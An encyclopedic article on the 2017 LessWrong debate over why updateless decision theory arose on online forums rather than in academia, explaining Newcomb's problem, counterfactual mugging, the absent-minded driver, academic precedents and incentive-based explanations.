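# "Intellectual Progress Inside and Outside Academia" (2017): the debate over why updateless decision theory came from online forums

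## The 2017 conversation and the decision theory behind it

"Intellectual Progress Inside and Outside Academia" is a 2017 post on LessWrong, a public discussion site that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2009. It reproduces part of a Facebook conversation about why people outside universities had come up with some ideas that academics had missed. The examples were the digital currency Bitcoin and updateless decision theory, an account of rational choice that the computer engineer Wei Dai had posted on LessWrong in 2009. GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong, lists the post under the name of Ben Pace, who was then helping to rebuild LessWrong, and dates it 2 September 2017.

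Pace copied the comments with the commenters' permission, sorted them into threads, and left out the threads of people who did not want their replies made public. He added no argument of his own. The published version is a selection from a conversation among people who mostly knew each other's views already, none of whom had made a career in academic decision theory.

Wei Dai opened the conversation with a question to Yudkowsky, who had co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI was a non-profit outside the universities that worked on the theory of AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. Stuart Armstrong was a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, Vladimir Slepnev worked at Google and had attended a MIRI workshop, and Rob Bensinger was on MIRI's staff. Qiaochu Yuan, a mathematician by training, wondered whether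 "academia" was a single thing, and Maxim Kesin made one comment, about what it takes to join.

### How the argument started

The debate began two weeks earlier in the comments on an unrelated LessWrong post. On 19 August, according to GreaterWrong, a user called DragonGod published "The Reality of Emergence", a reply to an old essay in which Yudkowsky had dismissed "emergence" as an empty explanation. One commenter agreed with DragonGod but doubted that correcting Yudkowsky in such detail was worth the time. The commenter wrote that Yudkowsky had made lots of mistakes, and that the biggest were probably "betting against academia and betting against neural networks".

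The critic was evidently Slepnev. Later in the exchange, the critic seems to be recalling a talk at "the Cambridge conference", and MIRI lists Slepnev among the speakers at a conference on decision theory and AI that it co-organised there. Wei Dai also quoted one of the LessWrong comments to Slepnev on Facebook as Slepnev's own. Slepnev knew the theory in dispute and gave a popular introduction to one version of it in the talk behind *[LINK] Vladimir Slepnev talks about logical counterfactuals*.

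Slepnev complained that the whole enterprise would have had more work, discussion and credibility if it had been inside academia from the beginning. Wei Dai disagreed, saying that academics had published dozens of papers on one puzzle in decision theory, the absent-minded driver problem, without getting very far, and that the same incentives might have misled Yudkowsky had he joined them. Slepnev replied that nobody outside the universities had thought of the driver problem, and that most of what updateless decision theory needed had come from academics. Wei Dai answered that the fair comparison was results per unit of work, since so few outsiders had the means to do research at all.

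Slepnev then suggested that academics might be unable to do certain steps within each field, even though they could do the work before and after. This suggestion shaped the rest of the debate. Wei Dai called such a step the "outsider step" and, on reflection, thought Slepnev's explanation more likely than his own claim that academics could make no progress in entire fields.

When Wei Dai took the matter to Facebook, he asked Yudkowsky what was keeping academia from "taking or even recognizing" such steps. This raises two questions, why academics didn't invent the theory and why they didn't recognize it once it existed. No academic published updateless decision theory before 2009, although nothing prevented one from doing so. Anybody could read it from 2009 on, but when Wei Dai looked at citations in Google Scholar in 2017, he could find no sign that academics had picked up the ideas that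 Slepnev and the MIRI researchers had presented at Cambridge two years before. He suspected that the first failure leads to the second, because people who cannot take a step also cannot see that it is missing, or notice when somebody else has taken it. But checking an idea is often easier than having it, so a field might be poor at inventing something and quick to adopt it. Slepnev attributed the failure of recognition to "simple miscommunication on our part", which, if true, still leaves the failure of invention unexplained.

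The participants cared because of AI alignment. If academics could not make this kind of conceptual progress in decision theory, Wei Dai feared that they might not manage it in alignment either, where he thought failure would be far worse. He was not sure that more decision theory would help with alignment, so for him the theory was mainly a test case. The answer also had practical consequences, because Wei Dai was trying to persuade philanthropic funders to back particular alignment ideas. Yudkowsky believed that academics who took such money could not produce what he would call real work, whereas Slepnev wanted his friends to make the effort to get their ideas into journals. Wei Dai also worried that if outsiders followed Slepnev's advice and became more like academics without knowing what was wrong with academia, they might lose the ability they were trying to share.

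### Newcomb's problem

Whether updateless decision theory was an advance depends on what it does that older theories do not. Decision theory is the study of which option a rational agent should choose, given its beliefs and aims. Much of the academic debate has been about a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969.

An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one holding $1,000 and an opaque one holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A very reliable predictor has already forecast the choice, and put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it expected the agent to leave the $1,000.

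Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the act with the best expected causal consequences. The predictor has already filled the boxes, so the agent's choice can't change what is in them. Let q be the agent's probability that the million is there. Taking one box is worth q × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth q × $1,000,000 + $1,000. CDT therefore recommends taking both boxes, which is worth $1,000 more whatever q is.

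Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act with the highest expected value conditional on choosing it. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. An agent should then expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 given that it takes one box, and 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000 given that it takes both. EDT therefore recommends taking one box, and with these prizes it does so whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%.

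Defenders of CDT accept that their agents usually leave with $1,000, but reply that the predictor has chosen to reward irrational people. They also object to EDT, using an example in which smoking is harmless but a single gene causes both a taste for smoking and cancer. Smoking would then be evidence of having the gene, so EDT seems to advise against it, even though abstaining wouldn't prevent cancer. Whether EDT really gives that advice is disputed.

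### Counterfactual mugging

A second puzzle, which Vladimir Nesov posted on LessWrong in 2009, shows what is new in Wei Dai's theory. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid the $100 on tails. The agent knows all this. The coin has landed tails, and the predictor is asking for the money.

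| Policy | If heads | If tails | Expected value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | +$10,000 | −$100 | 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950 |
| Refuse when asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, paying is plainly the better policy, where a policy is a rule that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. After tails, paying loses $100 and gains nothing, and in the standard version of the puzzle CDT and EDT both refuse. The two theories disagree over Newcomb's problem because CDT judges an act by what it causes and EDT by what it indicates. Their agreement here matters because it comes from a step they share. Both begin by updating on the observation "tails", which removes the heads outcome from the calculation, and after that no way of weighing acts can make the $10,000 count.

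An agent following either theory would have promised to pay if asked early enough. Economists call this kind of conflict between earlier and later preferences dynamic inconsistency. GreaterWrong's reference entry *Updateless Decision Theory* works out how early the promise must come, assuming the predictor makes its forecast by scanning and simulating the agent. An EDT agent will agree to pay at any time before it learns how the coin fell, because it treats its own decision as evidence about the simulation. A CDT agent will agree only before the scan, because afterwards a promise can no longer cause a favourable forecast and would only give the agent a 50% chance of losing $100.

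Updateless decision theory (UDT) removes the conflict by never moving to the later point of view. The agent chooses the policy that looks best from its prior, the beliefs it held before taking any observation into account, and does what that policy prescribes in its situation. It pays in the mugging. It also takes one box in Newcomb's problem, because UDT weighs consequences roughly as EDT does.

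Despite its name, an updateless agent still responds to evidence, since its policy can prescribe different actions after different observations. Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) gives an example with an urn of five red and five white balls. An AI must state the probability that each ball drawn will be red, and it earns a score that rewards accurate probabilities. The policy with the highest expected score under the prior gives 5/10 for the first ball and, if that one was red, 4/9 for the second. An ordinary Bayesian, who revises probabilities with each draw, would give the same numbers. UDT and ordinary updating differ only in special cases, such as when what the agent would do in one possible situation affects what happens to it in another.

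Someone can accept all the arithmetic and still refuse to pay, because the agent knows that the coin landed tails. The $4,950 was the value of a gamble that is now over, and a person who wanted to be bound by it should have signed something beforehand. A defender of UDT can reply that nobody can foresee every such bargain and sign up in time, whereas an updateless agent behaves as if it had already made all the commitments it would have wanted to make. This particularly appeals to people who think about AI because, as the GreaterWrong entry points out, a machine whose present and future preferences conflict has a reason to rewrite itself, and self-modification is risky. The reply shows that it would be useful to be the kind of agent that pays. But more arithmetic will not settle the main disagreement, which is whether paying is therefore rational for an agent that already knows it has lost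 the toss.

The same entry gives an example that is closer to ordinary life and less comfortable. Alice threatens to hunt Bob down and beat him if he steals from her, and he steals something small. Revenge would now leave her worse off, so under CDT she should let it go, which is why her threat is not credible in standard game theory. Under UDT she should carry it out, provided that people seldom steal from those who always retaliate, because then she will rarely have to take revenge.

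### Copies, and the related theories

Even an agent following CDT or EDT may pay in the mugging if the predictor makes its forecast by running a simulation. An agent who hears "tails" then cannot be sure that it is not the simulation, and if it is, its answer will decide whether the real agent receives $10,000. This is an example of anthropic reasoning, which concerns what to believe given that you exist as an observer or might be one of several copies. Several people in the 2017 conversation had come to UDT partly because of it.

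*Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017) applied a similar approach to Sleeping Beauty, the best-known puzzle of this type. Sleeping Beauty goes to sleep, and somebody tosses a fair coin. On heads she wakes once. On tails she wakes twice, and the second time she has no memory of the first. Philosophers dispute whether, on waking, she should give tails a probability of 1/2 or 2/3. Armstrong asked what she should do instead. Suppose that at each waking she can buy, for x dollars, a ticket that pays $1 on tails. If she adds up the gains from all her wakings, the policy of buying is worth 0.5 × (−x) + 0.5 × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 1.5x, so she should buy at any price below about 67 cents. If she cares about the average gain per waking, the policy is worth 0.5 − x, so she should buy only below 50 cents. The two limits match the two disputed probabilities, but they differ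 because of her attitude to her other wakings, and Armstrong argued that such attitudes do change the right decision. On Facebook he said outright that anthropic probability does not exist. Yudkowsky was not persuaded that decision theory could get rid of the problem, so the outsiders disagreed among themselves about how much UDT had achieved.

Two related theories come up throughout the debate. In Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (TDT), an agent chooses as if it were fixing the output of the computation it shares with any copies or predictions of itself, so it takes one box in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, wrote up a version of this idea for academic readers in 2017 as functional decision theory (FDT). In *Decision Theory for AI safety*, the abstract of a talk at Cambridge, Ngo (2018) wrote that FDT had some appealing properties but was underspecified. UDT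 had a similar gap. An agent that treats its choice as the output of a computation has to work out what would follow if that computation gave a different output, and in 2017 nobody had a settled account of how to do that.

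## How the theory was assembled online, and what academics already had

Wei Dai was looking for an account of anthropic reasoning, not a solution to Newcomb's problem. In November 2025, in the comments under his post *Trying to understand my own cognitive edge*, he recalled trying many ideas without finding a satisfactory one and eventually looking to decision theory as the source of probability theory. His insight, as he remembered it, was that an agent that never updated could avoid the whole problem of anthropic reasoning.

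He had been working on such questions in public for years before LessWrong existed. *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* places him on the Cypherpunks mailing list from 1994, the Extropians list from 1997 and the everything-list, where people discussed whether all possible universes exist, from 1998. On 29 March 2006 he sent the everything-list a message that he later called a "proto-UDT". Wei Dai (2006), in *proper behavior for a mathematical substructure*, described how an ideal decision maker would proceed:

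1. Identify the mathematical structure that corresponds to itself at this moment.
2. Find the larger structures, or possible worlds, that contain it.
3. Decide which of those worlds it cares about.
4. For each option, deduce what taking it would do in each of those worlds.
5. Take the option whose consequences it prefers overall.

The agent never estimates how likely it is to be in one of these worlds rather than another, so the procedure avoids anthropic reasoning. But the agent considers only worlds that contain it in its present state. In the counterfactual mugging, the agent could receive the $10,000 only in a world where it sees something different, so the 2006 version doesn't obviously cover that case.

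Within ninety minutes Brent Meeker objected that the agent seemed to be both inside the structure and outside it, making choices. Wei Dai answered the same evening that no agent can deduce its own decision before making it. If there were a method, somebody could build an AI that applied it to itself and then did the opposite. Most of the others who replied wanted to talk about what exists rather than how to decide. Wei Dai recalled that only Hal Finney, a fellow member of the Cypherpunks list, seriously tried to understand his early decision theory.

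### Cooperating with a copy

Wei Dai says his early theory was also more complicated than necessary, because he had added something to make it defect against its own copy. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose they get 5 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 6 and the other player gets 0. Defecting gets you one more whatever the other player does, so the standard advice is to defect. But an exact copy will choose as you do, so you get 5 if you cooperate and 1 if you defect.

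Wei Dai recalls that he noticed his theory would cooperate with a copy, took this for a mistake, and complicated the theory to prevent it. The 2006 message contains no such complication, so the detail depends on his memory nearly twenty years later. If he remembers correctly, he still accepted the academic consensus on this point despite working outside academia.

Yudkowsky had hinted that cooperation might be rational, alluding to an unpublished theory of his own. He outlined it on 19 August 2009 in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*. If one calculator on Mars and another on Venus are both working out 123 × 456, someone who knows exactly how both are set up but hasn't done the calculation is uncertain what they will display. Once that person learns that the Mars calculator shows 56,088, they can conclude that the Venus calculator does too, although neither affects the other. An agent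 using timeless decision theory (TDT) thinks of its own choice in the same way, so it cooperates with its copy.

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, had already reached this conclusion. Issa Rice's *Timeline of decision theory* lists his 1985 book as introducing "superrationality". Hofstadter argued that equally rational players should cooperate because they can expect to reason alike. Yudkowsky added a proposal for how to represent the connection formally.

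Wei Dai got his other hint from Nesov's counterfactual mugging, posted in March 2009. Dai's old idea seemed to fit it, and he began looking for a simple formulation that would solve all the problems then known.

### The first version and its bug

Wei Dai posted *Towards a New Decision Theory* on 13 August 2009, six days before Yudkowsky's outline. He introduced it as an attempt to combine ideas from the forum with a few of his own, since Yudkowsky seemed unlikely to publish soon.

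In this version, which he later called UDT1, the agent is a program that receives an input X, containing all its memories and sensory data, and returns an output Y. The world is a larger program that runs the agent. The agent may not know which program its world is, so it has preferences about a list of possible programs. Its output affects every program that runs the agent on X or runs something logically equivalent, such as a predictor's accurate model of the agent. These include worlds in which the agent itself never sees X, which is why UDT1 can handle the counterfactual mugging. For each possible output, the agent estimates how all the programs would run, then returns the output with the highest expected utility.

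In February 2010 Wei Dai posted a counterexample to his own theory. In it, somebody copies you and gives one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2. Each copy chooses A or B without communicating with the other. If they choose differently, each gets $10. Otherwise neither gets anything.

UDT1 looks for the best output for the number it has received. Suppose copy 1 reasons that if it chooses A, copy 2 will also choose A. By symmetry, if it chooses B, copy 2 will also choose B, so both options appear to be worth nothing. Suppose instead it reasons that if it chooses A, copy 2 will choose B. By symmetry, both options appear to be worth $10, so it may as well choose A. But copy 2 reasons the same way and also chooses A, so they get nothing.

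Wei Dai's correction, UDT1.1, was to choose a whole policy before looking at the input. There are four policies here:

| Policy | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | A | A | $0 |
| f₂ | B | B | $0 |
| f₃ | A | B | $10 |
| f₄ | B | A | $10 |

Both copies find that f₃ and f₄ are best. Since they run the same program, they break the tie in the same way, say in favour of f₃. Copy 1 then looks up its number and chooses A, and copy 2 chooses B.

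McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, states the general rule. For each policy f that the agent might implement, compute

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E),

where the sum runs over every possible history E. A history records how all the programs that the agent cares about would run, and U(E) is how much the agent values it. M(f, E) is the probability that history E would follow if the agent implemented f. The agent finds the policy f* with the highest total and, on receiving input X, returns f*(X). It can do the whole calculation before any input arrives.

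### What M leaves open

Wei Dai called M a "mathematical intuition" and did not explain how it works. McAllister points out that the formal theory doesn't even specify how much information M has about the world programs' source code. The omission matters because M can be made to do almost anything. One LessWrong reader showed that UDT1 would solve the two-copies problem without correction if its M assigned the right probabilities from the start. Another replied that this was cheating, because the first had chosen the answer and called it mathematical intuition.

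M is hard to specify because a deterministic program implements only one policy, so evaluating any other policy requires supposing a logical falsehood. This is like asking what the two calculators would show if 123 × 456 were 56,089. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz found the same difficulty in functional decision theory. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the agent must suppose something impossible, and Schwarz pointed out that a full account would have to specify how to compute probabilities under that supposition.

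Wei Dai himself named two more gaps. He called translating an agent's preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs a second major open problem. He also noted that the UDT1.1 correction works only when all the agents share the same code and preferences. A reader asked what would happen if the labels were ♠ and ♣ instead of 1 and 2, and the agents ran different programs. Neither agent could be sure that the other would put the symbols in the same order, so they might fail to coordinate even though they wanted the same thing. Wei Dai suspected that reasoning about logical connections might never be enough for agents who want different things to reach fair outcomes.

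### What the forum supplied

Wei Dai had the central idea by 2006, but made little headway with it until he joined LessWrong. The forum he had used before was also open to anybody and allowed instant replies, but on LessWrong other people were working on closely related problems. In July 2009 Yudkowsky posted decision problems that his own theory could not solve. Nesov had posted his puzzle as an open question, and Wei Dai had a solution to it before he had a problem that showed the solution's advantages.

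LessWrong users also corrected each other quickly and in public. In the comments on *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Wei Dai described a game in which you submit an AI to play the prisoner's dilemma above. Its opponents run TDT, and each believes it is equally likely to face another TDT agent or your AI. If you submit a CDT agent, the opponents calculate that cooperating has an expected payoff of 2.5 and defecting 1, so they cooperate. Your agent defects and gets 6. If you submit a TDT agent, everybody cooperates and it gets 5. Even a TDT agent would therefore submit a CDT agent, which seemed to refute Yudkowsky's claim that a TDT agent would have no reason to replace its own theory. Yudkowsky replied that the game fell outside the class of problems he had meant, but called it an interesting dilemma and admitted that his understanding of such cases was shaky.

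In *Intellectual Progress Inside and Outside Academia*, Yudkowsky said that mailing lists do better than journals because progress needs four layers of conversation: a thesis, a critique, a response and a counter-response. He thought journals seldom publish the last. In his view, authors are careless if they expect no critics, critics are careless if they expect no response, and people responding to critics are careless if they expect no counter-response. He had set out the idea on Facebook in December 2016.

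His evidence was mostly anecdotal, and he made a possible exception for analytic philosophy, where much of the academic work on Newcomb's problem appears. Wei Dai's 2006 exchange with Meeker also stopped after three layers. The history of UDT fits at least as well with the simpler explanation that a handful of capable people were interested in the same unusual problems at the same time.

Some of the work moved to a private mailing list on decision theory. In April 2010 Gary Drescher, whose 2006 book *Good and Real* had discussed some of the same ideas, sent the list a new problem, which Slepnev published on LessWrong only in May 2011. Wei Dai proposed a further version, UDT2, on the list in 2011. Rice's timeline describes 2010 to 2012 as a period of "more progress" but marks 2012 with "stagnation?". MIRI later held workshops and in November 2014 opened the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum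 for technical discussion. The Alignment Forum, a site for AI alignment research, followed in July 2018. These venues were better, but progress did not return to its 2009 pace. *UDT1.01 The Story So Far*, the opening post of a new series on UDT, appeared on the Alignment Forum in 2024.

### The absent-minded driver

Wei Dai and Slepnev disagreed in 2017 about whether academics had made progress on the absent-minded driver problem. The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced the problem in a 1997 paper on imperfect recall. A driver's route has two junctions that look identical, and at each he can exit or continue. Exiting at the first is worth 0, exiting at the second 4, and continuing past both 1. When he reaches a junction, he can't remember whether he has already passed one.

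In advance, he can only choose a probability p of continuing at any junction he reaches. The plan's expected payoff is 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p², which is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

Now suppose he has adopted this plan and finds himself at a junction. He always reaches the first junction and reaches the second 2/3 of the time, so he gives a probability of 1/(1 + 2/3) = 3/5 to being at the first. If he is there, a new value of p is worth 4p − 3p² from that point on. If he is at the second, it is worth 4(1 − p) + p = 4 − 3p. His expected payoff is

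3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p) = 1.6 + 1.2p − 1.8p².

This is highest at p = 1/3, where it equals 1.8, compared with 1.6 if he keeps to 2/3. So he wants to change his plan, although he knew from the start that he would reach a junction. If he always followed this reasoning and continued with probability 1/3, his average payoff would fall from 4/3 to 1.

Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry published a reply in the same year. They argued that the driver at a junction controls only what he does there, even though he can expect to reason the same way at the other junction. Suppose he takes it as given that he continues with probability 2/3 at the other junction. Exiting now is worth 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing is worth 2 if he is at the first junction and 1 if he is at the second, so its expected value is 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6. The two values are equal, so he has no reason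 to abandon the plan. With any other probability, he would strictly prefer either to exit or to continue, and so would have a reason to deviate.

UDT also gives 2/3, but by different reasoning. Aumann, Hart and Perry let the driver update on being at a junction but limit what he controls. A UDT agent controls its behaviour at both junctions and doesn't update. The driver gets 1/3 if he updates on where he might be and also counts the effects of his choice at both junctions.

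Wei Dai's complaint about this literature was therefore too harsh. Academics had found the conflict between planning and re-planning twelve years before UDT, and had a good answer almost immediately. *Games and Economic Behavior* printed the original paper, several replies and a response to the replies in one issue. Those are the three layers Yudkowsky would have predicted, but other authors continued the argument for years. The academics' answer was still narrower than UDT. An agent that took the predictor's forecast as given in the counterfactual mugging, as the driver takes his behaviour at the other junction, would refuse to pay.

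### The parts of UDT in academic work

In *Trying to understand my own cognitive edge*, Wei Dai credits himself with combining three ideas in UDT: not updating, choosing policies rather than single acts, and using logic to work out what would follow from a choice. Academics had published something close to each idea.

The oldest of these ideas was choosing a whole plan and keeping to it. In 1990 the philosopher Edward McClennen defended "resolute choice", in which an agent adopts a plan and carries it out even if it would otherwise prefer something else when the time comes. This addresses the same conflict between earlier and later preferences as UDT. But McClennen's agent keeps to a plan it has made, whereas a UDT agent pays in the mugging even if it had never thought about such a bargain. The philosopher David Gauthier argued in 1994 for assessing whole courses of action, and Rice's timeline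 quotes a passage that names him as a forerunner of this part of UDT.

The closest academic match for the idea of not updating is the "cohesive decision theory" that the philosopher Christopher Meacham published in 2010. Meacham's agent follows the plan with the highest expected value according to its initial beliefs. The journal had received the paper in 2008, before Nesov's puzzle or Wei Dai's first post, so an academic had independently arrived at a large part of UDT somewhat earlier. Meacham used the theory mainly to rebut the claim that every decision rule leads to disaster for agents who can't bind themselves, and mentioned its independent interest only in a footnote. The failure in this case was mainly in not seeing how much the idea might matter.

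The third part has the weakest precedent. In 2012 the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn argued that even causal decision theorists should take one box in Newcomb's problem. His causal model included the agent's decision process as something that can influence the prediction. This resembles treating a choice as the output of a computation, but the connection between the decision process and the prediction is still causal. It is less clear what Spohn's approach implies about two calculators that have never interacted.

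Joshua Von Korff may have put more of this together by 2007. In May of that year the philosopher Kenny Easwaran blogged about conversations with Von Korff, who had devised a decision procedure that takes one box in Newcomb's problem but still smokes in the gene example. According to a comment on *Counterfactual Mugging*, Von Korff had also come up with an equivalent of Nesov's puzzle and was looking into a version for algorithms. He later became an assistant professor at Georgia State. It is unclear whether he ever wrote the ideas up, so his work shows that people could work them out at the time, but not that they had entered the academic literature.

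LessWrong users argued about these precedents in March 2024, after Wei Dai remarked that academia had neither taken up nor rediscovered his ideas and must have some blind spots. Sylvester Kollin replied by citing McClennen, Meacham and Spohn, and suggested that combining Meacham's theory with Spohn's would give something very like a causal version of UDT. Sami Petersen suggested that the blind spot might be LessWrong's, since resolute choice had been in print since 1990 and had its own section in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*'s introductory article on dynamic choice.

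Wei Dai thought this unfair. He replied that the components had academic counterparts, but that he knew of nobody who had combined them before Soares and the philosopher Ben Levinstein wrote *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a paper on functional decision theory that MIRI announced in 2017. Meacham's and Spohn's papers both came out after his own posts. He accepted that Meacham's theory seemed equivalent to an updateless version of EDT or CDT, but said that it lacked the idea of the agent as an algorithm. He took a quick look at Spohn's paper and did not find the idea there either.

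Kollin questioned the combination's importance more than its novelty, and asked what was so special about it. Wei Dai answered that it had seemed to solve many of the problems he cared about at once. That was a good reason to pursue it, but it makes the "outsider step" smaller than it sounded in 2017. Philosophers already had the policies and the prior, but they lacked a way to reason about an agent's choice as the output of a computation. UDT used M for this, a function that nobody knew how to define.

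## Why universities did not produce it: incentives, choice of problems and method

By 2009 academics had published something close to most of the parts of updateless decision theory, but nobody at a university had put them together. Yudkowsky wrote on Facebook that asking why modern academia hadn't come up with the theory might be like asking why JC Penney, an American department store chain, hadn't. Few institutions in history have solved hard intellectual problems, so he thought only success needed an explanation. He believed that unusual conditions had once let academics in a few colleges in a few countries solve such problems, and that those conditions had ended.

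### Ordinary incentives

Yudkowsky listed several familiar problems. One is the principal-agent problem, in which universities and funders can't easily judge the research they pay for, so a researcher can do well without giving them what they want. Universities and funders then rely on measures such as publications, which become less reliable once people have a reason to aim at them (Goodhart's law). Competition makes this worse, because researchers who spend time on work that doesn't count lose ground in the major journals to those who don't. Eventually the skills disappear, since teachers who never learned to do real work can't teach it. In decision theory, Yudkowsky said, nobody was losing a bonus for writing papers about CDT.

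He gave the example of a psychologist, who could get ahead by putting a lot of undergraduates in a room and publishing a result with a p-value below 0.05. A p-value is the probability of getting data at least as striking as those observed if there were no real effect. Many such results were not found again when other people repeated the experiments. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of researchers, reported the results of repeating 100 published psychology studies. About 97% of the originals had found a statistically significant effect, but only 36% of the repeats did.

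Most of the people who exposed this problem were academics. Yudkowsky allowed for that by calling them heroes who did science in addition to the work their institutions rewarded. But this makes his explanation hard to test, because he can blame the system when academics fail and say they overcame it when they succeed.

He gave a fuller version in his book *Inadequate Equilibria* (November 2017). Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2017) reproduces the book's simplified model of research, in which a project goes ahead only if an academic wants to do it and a funder wants to pay. If academics take any clearly visible chance to earn two citations per working day, one of them will do 40 days' work that is sure to bring 80 citations. Funders want prestige, which the book measures in "microHawkings", or millionths of the prestige of an association with Stephen Hawking. If funders will pay a dollar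 for 20 microHawkings, one of them will pay $50,000 to be associated with Hawking.

Suppose a project would do a great deal of good but earn few citations and little prestige. An academic who cares only about doing good can't find a funder, and a funder with the same motive can't find a qualified academic. One altruist can often make up for a single fault in a system, but not for two at once. Yudkowsky therefore expected the situation to last even though many people in it could see what was wrong.

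The model fits UDT less well than it fits medical research, which needs money. Wei Dai developed his theory without a grant, and a philosopher with tenure could have done the same. Philosophers had also been citing one another's papers on Newcomb's problem for forty years, so a convincing new theory should have earned citations. The model can explain why no philosopher took this opportunity only if they expected their colleagues not to recognise the result as an answer, or if none of them saw the idea, which is a different problem from having no reason to pursue it.

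In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned medical research proposals to 142 expert reviewers at a leading medical school, producing 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs. Reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals close to their own expertise. The researchers did not think the reviewers' private interests could explain this pattern, and thought it more likely that experts have trouble judging unfamiliar ideas. Academic reviewers may therefore penalize novelty even when nobody gains by it, which is easy to mistake for an effect of incentives.

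In *Review of “Inadequate Equilibria,” by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Scott Aaronson described his own field, theoretical computer science, as having better incentives than most. It has plenty of well-defined problems, and even a complete outsider can get credit for solving one. Research needs no expensive equipment or approval from an ethics board. Yet Aaronson asked why the field had invented neither Bitcoin nor quantum computing, although it had laid some of the foundations for both. He wondered whether his colleagues overvalued difficult mathematics relative to simple but revolutionary insights. Some of them had started a conference, Innovations in Theoretical Computer Science, to correct this, but it gradually became much like the rest of the field.

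Slepnev asked Yudkowsky whether Aaronson's own work on quantum computing was an exception to the supposed decline. In the published threads, Yudkowsky did not answer and instead asked what academia would have to do before Slepnev gave up on it.

### What academics did achieve

Wei Dai thought general complaints about incentives explained too much, because academics had made other theoretical advances. They had produced complexity theory, which studies how much computation problems require, and zero-knowledge proofs, which let you prove you know a secret without revealing it. They had also produced the standard theories of rational choice, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s and by Leonard Savage in the 1950s. Wei Dai wanted a theory that could explain why academics take some steps and miss others, or why the situation had become so much worse in recent decades.

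His list also included public-key cryptography, in which anyone can encrypt a message with the recipient's public key, but reading it requires the recipient's private key. Qiaochu Yuan pointed out that GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, had invented this first. Wei Dai replied that academics had reinvented it independently about four years later, with far fewer resources. The mathematician Clifford Cocks worked out a system at GCHQ in 1973, and three researchers at MIT published an equivalent one in 1977. GCHQ kept its work secret until 1997, so the MIT group could not have copied it.

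Yuan accepted the reply, and the case supports Wei Dai. Public-key cryptography was a new idea about what secrecy requires as well as a technical improvement, so academics could at least sometimes make conceptual advances. GCHQ is also a poor example of an outsider, since it paid trained mathematicians to do research.

But the example is from the 1970s, and zero-knowledge proofs date from 1985. None of the achievements on Wei Dai's list rules out a later decline. Yuan also doubted that "academia" was uniform enough to have a single history, and found it odd to put von Neumann in the same category as everyone else.

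### Were researchers better in the 1940s?

Yudkowsky said that work on AI alignment might go differently with the researchers and incentives of the 1940s. Bensinger, his colleague at MIRI, wasn't convinced that those researchers had been any better at this sort of thinking. Physicists took about fifty years to go from finding Schrödinger's cat strange to accepting that large objects might really be in two states at once. Bensinger thought this conclusion was much more obvious than the case for working on decision theory to make AI safe. Even von Neumann held views about quantum mechanics that Bensinger considered non-naturalist. Bensinger also couldn't find better forecasting or strategy in the development of nuclear weapons than he would expect today, except perhaps in how close the effort to keep them secret came to succeeding.

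He also pointed out that Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good had known enough to start thinking about alignment, and that several of the researchers who met at Dartmouth College in 1956 took seriously the possibility that true AI was near. He argued that if researchers in the 1940s had been far better than those of the 2010s, and had not lost the ability overnight, at least one person in the 1950s or 1960s should have given alignment more than two hours' serious thought.

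In 1960 Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, warned in *Science* that people must make sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. This is close to a modern statement of the alignment problem, so Bensinger's claim was probably somewhat too strong. Still, Wiener's warning did not start a research field, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a golden age.

Bensinger suggested that people have always been bad at conceptual questions, and that the standard scientific methods of the twentieth century did little to help. On this view, many fields have slowed down because researchers have already made the advances that don't require conceptual innovation. Wei Dai combined this with his own view of online discussion, suggesting that past conceptual advances were the easiest ones and that mailing lists and blogs then made a few more possible. But progress would remain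 limited and would depend on bringing together enough hobbyists with the right interests, which rarely happens. He called this the best explanation he had seen so far.

The explanation that UDT was too hard fits its history after 2009, when progress slowed even on LessWrong, but fits the original discovery less well. The idea of choosing a policy from the prior takes a page to explain and uses only mathematics that Nozick's readers already had in 1969. If academics missed it because it was too hard, the difficulty must have been in seeing that the question was worth asking.

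Bensinger's account of scientific method could explain that. Before about 1880, he suggested, people were good at exploring strange hypotheses but didn't demand enough precision or testability. Between roughly 1880 and 1980 they demanded both and made very fast progress, but they became slow to explore anything that wasn't obviously precise and testable, and so neglected "weird" subjects at the edges of science. His examples were Newcomb's problem and the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every possible outcome of a measurement occurs. Some people learned to combine strange hypotheses with rigour only towards the end of the century, in scattered places such as the Extropians mailing list, Drescher's philosophical work and Philip Tetlock's research on forecasting.

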